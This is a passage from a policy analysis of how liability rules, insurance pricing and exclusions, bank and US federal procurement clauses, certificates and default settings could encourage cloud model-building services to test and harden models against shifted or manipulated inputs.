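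In many states, someone who challenges a product's design has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. Robust training is an obvious candidate because it adds little to the price of a small image model. The manufacturer would answer that it lowers accuracy and could cause more accidents than it prevents. Better data would be a stronger alternative for the mower. Most states also bar product-liability claims for purely financial loss, so the lender would do little better than in Europe.

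One bill in Congress would expand AI developers' liability and another would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems, count financial loss as harm and restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if the developers publish details of the model and its known failures. Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. California has already made a smaller change. Since January 2026, firms there cannot defend themselves by arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

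### What an insurer needs to know

Insurance turns an uncertain future claim into a yearly bill, which a manager is more likely to notice. To set the premium for the mower company, an insurer needs three numbers:

expected claims = dangerous encounters × failure rate × damages per injury

With 1,000 encounters a year, a failure rate of 0.4% and €50,000 per injury, expected claims are €200,000. If the insurer adds 40% for expenses and risk, the premium is €280,000. After the first two measures, the failure rate falls to 0.1% and the premium to €70,000. The company spends €40,000 on precautions and saves €210,000 in premiums.

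A careful company gets that discount only if the insurer can tell it from a careless one. Suppose half of all mower companies are careful and half are not. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone about €175,000, so taking precautions no longer lowers a company's premium. Insurance could then make matters worse, because a careless company would no longer pay for its own accidents.

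A robustness test measures the failure rate. On 10,000 pictures of people near a mower at dusk, the careful company's model would miss about 10 and the careless company's about 40, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Labelling the pictures would cost about $560 at the rates assumed earlier, though taking them would cost more. Insurers already do something similar. They often base AI policies on simulations of how likely errors are, which amounts to an audit of the technology, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

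Tests can't show how often dangerous situations or attacks occur, but an insurer with claims from thousands of firms could eventually estimate this better than any one customer could. So far, insurers have little loss history.

### Exclusions and dedicated policies

Older business insurance policies often covered AI without mentioning it, as the law firm Fenwick explains. For example, a policy for software errors could cover a faulty model. Insurers are now excluding AI from some policies and selling separate cover for it.

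The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has produced three optional exclusions dated January 2026. The one that matters most to a manufacturer, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) for product liability, removes cover for injury and property damage arising from "generative artificial intelligence". The other two, described in National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, apply to general liability policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for such policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

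It is unclear whether these exclusions affect ordinary predictive models. ISO's definition, reproduced in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers systems that are trained on data and can "create content or responses". A credit score or a signal to stop a blade is a response in the loosest sense, but few people would call the models that produce them generative. American courts usually interpret ambiguous exclusions in the policyholder's favour, so the mower company would have a good case for coverage.

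The lender has more reason to worry about "absolute" exclusions, which remove cover for AI of any kind. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports them in some policies for professional errors and for claims against directors, which are policies that deal with financial losses. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Marsh, an insurance broker that sells cover to many large firms, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions.

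The market for AI-specific insurance is small but growing. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. The insurer Cowbell will start selling a policy in January 2027 to small and medium-sized American firms that use AI agents. It can cover inaccurate or unsafe outputs, claims of discrimination and bodily injury.

Some insurance conditions are poorly suited to automatic model building. Bloomberg Law notes that some policies cover a model only if the customer has declared it, and only for its declared purpose. A lender that retrains every month would need to check that each new version still qualifies. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which might rule out a neural network or a large combination of decision trees. A robustness requirement would give insurers a better way to separate good risks from bad ones, because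 a model that is hard to explain can still pass a demanding test.

### When many models fail together

Insurers rely on most customers having no accident in a given year. Suppose one insurer covers 10,000 customers of the same cloud service, each with a 1% chance of losing €100,000. It expects to pay €10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will be between about €8 million and €12 million in 19 years out of 20. If one flaw in the service causes all the losses at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and €1 billion in a bad one. The average is the same, but the insurer needs enough capital to survive the bad year, and it has to charge higher premiums to cover the cost of holding that capital.

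The earlier finding that searched networks often fail on the same pictures makes it plausible that an insurer would face many claims at once. But those networks had all learned from the same data, and models built from different customers' data should have less in common. An insurer can also limit how many users of one service it covers, or charge them more if the service's models share weaknesses. It would then have a reason to test the services, and a provider might listen to an insurer that covers 10,000 of its customers.

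Large cloud firms may not need insurance, because they can pay most claims out of their own funds. Without insurers, their models lose an outside check, but the firms still have the full incentive to prevent claims because they keep everything they save by doing so. However, Hindustan Times reports that losses from a major incident could exceed even the largest AI developers' reserves, and that some industry officials want the US government to cover part of the liability. Such a guarantee would lower s again, and taxpayers would pay the difference.

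Liability gives small customers little reason to prevent accidents they couldn't pay for. A mower company with €300,000 in assets that faces €5 million in claims would go bankrupt after paying 6% of them. Compulsory insurance would help if the premium depended on test results. According to A&O Shearman, Germany's parliament has asked the government to consider compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers, but not for makers of AI in general. Without insurance, the victims would seek the remaining €4.7 million from someone else. They could claim it from the cloud provider if a court found that the provider had made a defective component. The provider would then have good reason to care how its smallest customers test their models.

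## How buyers, certificates and default settings could spread robustness

Even without an accident or a new law, a large customer can refuse to buy from a cloud provider that never tests its models. Certificates could help smaller customers do the same, and better default settings would reach customers who have never heard of robustness. Buyers and cloud firms have used all three methods to improve security and keep services running, but much less to deal with models that fail on changed or manipulated inputs.

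### What a large buyer can demand

In the invented example of a service with 100,000 customers, a robustness requirement left the provider $1.8 million a year short. At a 30% margin, the provider would earn that much profit on $6 million of sales, which is less than 2% of the service's revenue. The requirement would cover its cost if buyers who together spend $6 million a year would otherwise go elsewhere. Government departments or a group of banks could spend enough to have this influence, but a small lender could not.

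A bank could ask for four things in its contract for a model-building service:

- The bank tests each new model on recent loans that the provider has never seen. It needs about 1,800 of them to measure an accuracy near 95% to within one percentage point.
- The provider runs a named attack with the bank's perturbation budget, such as 5% on stated income, and reports the result.
- The provider gives notice before it changes how the service searches for models, and keeps the old version available for a time.
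- The bank may inspect how the provider tests its service, and may leave if the tests stop.

Banks or federal agencies already have rights that resemble three of these. The named attack would be new.

### How banks got audit rights

Financial regulators wanted banks to be able to inspect their cloud suppliers and switch to others. Google Cloud responded by tailoring its contracts to particular industries, according to WatersTechnology's *Google Cloud Platform Bends to Regulation at SLA Level*. Suzanne Frey, a Google Cloud vice president, said that "regulators care about what kinds of contracts these banks are signing".

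DORA, the EU's financial resilience law, has since made such terms compulsory. Under the provision reproduced in Advisera's *Article 30*, a bank's contract must describe the service and state its service levels in writing. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, and require the supplier to take part in penetration tests. A person who submitted a question to EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, called the word "unrestricted" very troublesome. Google still rewrote its terms, and Google Cloud's *EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* tells customers who need the new version to ask for it.

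This precedent is encouraging because supervisors moved first and every bank then had to make the same demand, so no bank had to argue for it alone. A bank whose lending depends on an automatic service could probably use its audit rights today to ask how that service tests the models it builds. But Google changed the terms only for financial customers. A provider could respond to a robustness clause in the same way, by selling a tested version to banks and leaving the standard service unchanged.

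Inspections are also expensive. Orange, the French telecoms company, is one of the 19 suppliers that EU supervisors have classed as critical. Alliancy's *Un an après l'application effective de DORA* reports that Orange's audit has already taken a year, with no result expected before February 2027. Orange set up a team of security, technical and legal staff and hired outside law firms. That work reduced about thirty points of concern to nine. An Orange executive thinks three to five months would be enough for future audits. A large cloud firm can afford this, but a small vendor of model-building software might not be able to.

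So far, the supervisors have focused mainly on interruptions. The ECB's (2025) guide to cloud outsourcing refers to risks that could materially disrupt critical functions. The ECB's priorities for 2027 to 2029 include a review of how far banks depend on cloud firms, and Libnanews' *Banks* describes the central question as whether a bank can carry on if a supplier fails. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, about 29% of which began with a supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. The main causes were system failures, outside events and payment problems. These figures might never include a credit model that ran all year but returned bad scores.

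That could change as supervisors pay more attention to AI. In July 2026, they issued a statement on how financial firms should manage the risks from the most advanced AI models. The statement does not bind AI suppliers, but Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* expects banks to pass the pressure on through their contracts. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* that supervisors also expect to oversee AI firms directly. However, Clancy and Pielichata (2026) warn in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that supervisors' control over cloud providers could still be weak, even though the list of critical suppliers includes some European subsidiaries of American firms.

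### Tests in American federal purchasing

US federal rules are more specific about testing. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, covers contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025. Agencies must test the systems on offer before choosing one, as far as practicable, and the contract must let them test again regularly, for example every quarter. For independent tests, an agency must use data it has defined itself. These data should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to the data the system will process in use.

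This last rule could expose shifts that the cloud services' own validation scores miss, though a federal lender would still have to wait some months for repayment records. The memo does not prescribe an attack, a perturbation budget or a pass mark. It encourages but does not require agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version, and restore the old version if the new one falls short.

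The memo probably covers automatic model building, because its definition of an AI system includes software made mainly for developing AI. Its strictest terms apply to "high-impact" uses, which include decisions about credit and employment. An agency that buys a model-building service could test it only by building several models with it and testing those.

Requirements of this kind have also survived a change of president. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, explain that the Biden and Trump administrations both issued memos with minimum risk practices for federal AI, and trace them to a decade of advocacy by researchers, campaigners and industry. A government that dislikes regulating private firms may still want the AI it buys to work.

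Federal healthcare agencies had until April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI, but exceptions weaken the rules somewhat. According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, an agency's chief AI officer can exempt small pilots and waive a requirement that would impede critical operations. The rules don't cover private hospitals, though these hospitals could copy the tests. The kidney-injury model described earlier relied partly on when staff ordered blood tests, so a hospital would learn more from a trial on its own records than from the vendor's score. Many American hospitals already buy supplies through joint purchasing organisations, which could write the test once and share the cost of running it.

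### How one federal clause shrank

A broad demand can narrow during drafting, as happened at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US government. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". After industry objected, the June version covered only large language models, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The clause that took effect on 19 October applies only if a language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and handles government data directly, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). It would not cover a loan model built from a table, but it could cover a language model that an agency fine-tunes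 with the same cloud service.

Some of its terms would suit a robustness clause. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that a contractor must tell the government within seven days about any change that makes the model's performance materially worse. The government can run its own automated tests and suspend use at any time. Under the June draft, it could keep its test questions secret, which stops vendors from preparing for them but also makes a bad result harder to dispute. Requirements also pass down to subcontractors that handle government data, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A government buyer can therefore reach a cloud provider it has no contract with.

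The main quality requirement is much softer. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. This requirement replaced most of an earlier set of "unbiased AI principles", which the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman called technically and contractually unworkable in FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. A contract that demanded only "robust AI" would invite the same objection. If a clause specifies the attack, its budget and the minimum score, the contractor can plan for it and both sides can check the result.

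### What a credible label would be worth

Customers too small to negotiate could look for a robustness label instead. In the earlier example, robustness was worth $40 to the customer and cost the provider $25, but the customer doubted the provider's claim and offered only $10. If a label is right nine times out of ten, the customer should be willing to pay $36, which leaves $11 for the label and the provider's profit. The label has to be right at least 62.5% of the time for the customer's payment to cover the provider's $25 cost.

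Small vendors would find it harder to keep the cost of a label below $11 per customer. If certification costs $100,000 a year, that is $1 per customer for a provider with 100,000 customers and $100 per customer for a vendor with 1,000.

A similar difference appeared in 2020, when the European Commission consulted on a voluntary label for AI outside the high-risk category. The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* analysed 408 position papers, of which at least 52 discussed the label. At least 21 were sceptical and at least eight were in favour. The sceptics objected to the burden, especially on small firms, or doubted that a label would work, and some expected it to confuse consumers. The sceptics included at least 11 business associations and three small or medium-sized firms, while most of the large companies that mentioned the label,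 at least four, leaned in favour.

The counts are minimums because the researchers recorded no more than three main arguments per paper. Four companies are too few to show what large firms think. They may also have supported the label for commercial reasons, since a label that costs rivals more per customer gives a large firm an advantage.

### When a certificate misleads

A label does harm if firms can get it without doing the work. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with the privacy seal TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A lightly checked seal is worth most to a site that visitors would otherwise distrust. The same could happen with robustness labels, and a provider that had improved its models would then gain little by saying so.

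Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all obtained certificates for some of their AI services under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management published in 2023. An auditor checks that the firm has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks, tested its systems against criteria it has chosen, and kept records. The standard does not specify any attacks to test against or set a minimum score. A certified provider could give a customer an image model with 0% robust accuracy and keep its certificate, as long as it had followed its own procedures. Customers can still ask a certified provider about its test criteria, because it must have written them down.

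Cloud security certificates have a similar limitation. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky worked with the three largest providers and several reinsurers on *Cloud Reassurance* (2024), which concludes that existing standards and certificates only partly show how a provider and its customers would cope with a major unforeseen event. It also cites a 2023 US Treasury report, which found that many financial institutions, though tightly regulated, struggled to get information about cloud risks, including the results of security tests.

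Purchasing rules can lead buyers to give a weak certificate too much weight. Under the GSA clause, a contractor can use certification materials as evidence that it chose its subcontractors carefully, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). DORA allows financial firms to contract only with suppliers that meet appropriate information security standards, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* shows. If buyers accepted a management certificate as proof of robustness, even a demanding contract would add paperwork without making the models more robust.

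A better certificate would be based on tests of the models the service produces. An auditor could keep 100 datasets secret, use the cloud service to build a model from each, and test every model for robustness. At $30 per build and at most $6 per test, the computing would cost under $4,000, though staff time would cost far more. The auditor would then publish the results and use new datasets the next year, so that providers could not tune their services to the old ones. The lender could learn from such a certificate how models from this service usually perform, but would still need to test its own model.

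*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommends a task force to work out how to conduct and fund outside audits of AI. An auditor whom the provider chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so providers might instead pay into a common fund that assigns auditors. A provider that expects to score well would probably join first, and its rivals would follow only if buyers began to ask for their results.

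### What security defaults achieved

A default affects everyone who does not change it. In late 2019, Microsoft began switching on protections, including a second login step, for new business customers of its identity service. It reported in 2022 that organisations with these defaults had 80% fewer compromised accounts than its customers as a whole. Google automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step verification in 2021, and reported that compromised accounts among them fell by half. These differences are large, but neither company assigned the protection at random, so part of them may reflect who kept it.

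Providers have also changed default settings to prevent mistakes that their contracts treat as the customer's responsibility. Customers of Amazon's S3 storage service had exposed files by accident for years, and since April 2023 Amazon has blocked public access to new storage areas unless the customer allows it.

These precedents support automatic testing more strongly than they support automatic robust training. A second login step takes a few seconds, suits almost every customer and leaves the service's results unchanged. The provider can also see when someone hijacks an account. Adversarial training changes the model, has to match a particular threat and may reduce accuracy, while its benefits are hard to see. Testing shares only one of these drawbacks, the need to choose a threat.

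### Three designs for a requirement

A provider could start with a report and add stronger measures later. The computing costs below are based on the earlier prices, and the last row is for a service that searches among neural networks and hardens only the one it selects.

| Requirement | Added computing per build | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness report with every model | Almost nothing for the lender's table, $1 to $6 for an image network | Customers ignore it |
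| Minimum score for sensitive uses | The same test, plus any rebuilding | Customers conceal the use or aim only at the test |
| Robust training unless the customer opts out | About $2 to $22 | Accuracy falls and customers opt out |

A report would show the lender its 95% accuracy next to the 76% for self-employed borrowers and the 75% that remains when applicants can adjust their details. The lender would have to tell the service which columns applicants fill in themselves. Unlike Azure's dashboard, the report should appear automatically, because a customer who doesn't suspect a problem has little reason to request it.

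Suppose 5% of 100,000 customers would switch on an optional test and 90% would leave an automatic one running. Making the test automatic would then increase the number of tested models from 5,000 to 90,000. Even at $1.20 each, the price for a small image network, the tests would cost only $108,000 a year. The first provider to make this change might lose sales to a rival that doesn't show customers poor results, so a report format common to all providers would make the change easier.

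The cloud provider could set a minimum score. If a customer selected "consumer credit", the service wouldn't open an endpoint until the model passed or a named person recorded a reason for overriding the result. A model that approves everyone would pass a test of stability alone, so the provider could instead require the model to catch a minimum share of defaulters who manipulate their applications. With a threshold of 60% under the DeepFool attack, the ordinary Lending Club transformer would have failed and the robust one would have passed.

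No single threshold would suit every lender, because some tables contain more useful information than others. A provider could start by requiring customers to explain a low score, then set firm limits once it had results from many similar models. Customers could still avoid the check by choosing the wrong category or running the model on their own machines.

Making robust training the default for image models would be a mistake at present, because a customer who saw accuracy fall by 11 or 12 points would switch it off, and might switch off the tests as well. It makes more sense for tabular loan data, at least when the winning model is not a set of decision trees.

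The service could keep the ordinary model, harden a copy and let the customer choose between them. This takes no more training than hardening alone, because the ordinary model already exists. The service could preselect the robust copy only when it scores less than one percentage point below the ordinary model on the customer's main measure. Under this rule, it would preselect the robust version of the Lending Club transformer but the ordinary version of the ResNet-18.

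### Subsidies and shared tests

Brundage and colleagues also want governments to pay for computing power so that academics can check AI companies' claims. That would help researchers who study very large models. Computing is already cheap for the models that automatic services usually build, so a subsidy there would do more good if it paid for test data and the people who prepare it.

Trial loans to people with no credit history, for example, would cost a lender about $390,000 in losses. If a public body paid for one set of these loans and 1,000 lenders used it, the cost would be $390 per lender. The body would have to protect the borrowers' privacy and choose columns that most lenders record. It would also have to keep some of the loans secret and replace them regularly, because lenders would otherwise tune their models to the shared test, and borrowers in a later recession might behave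 differently.
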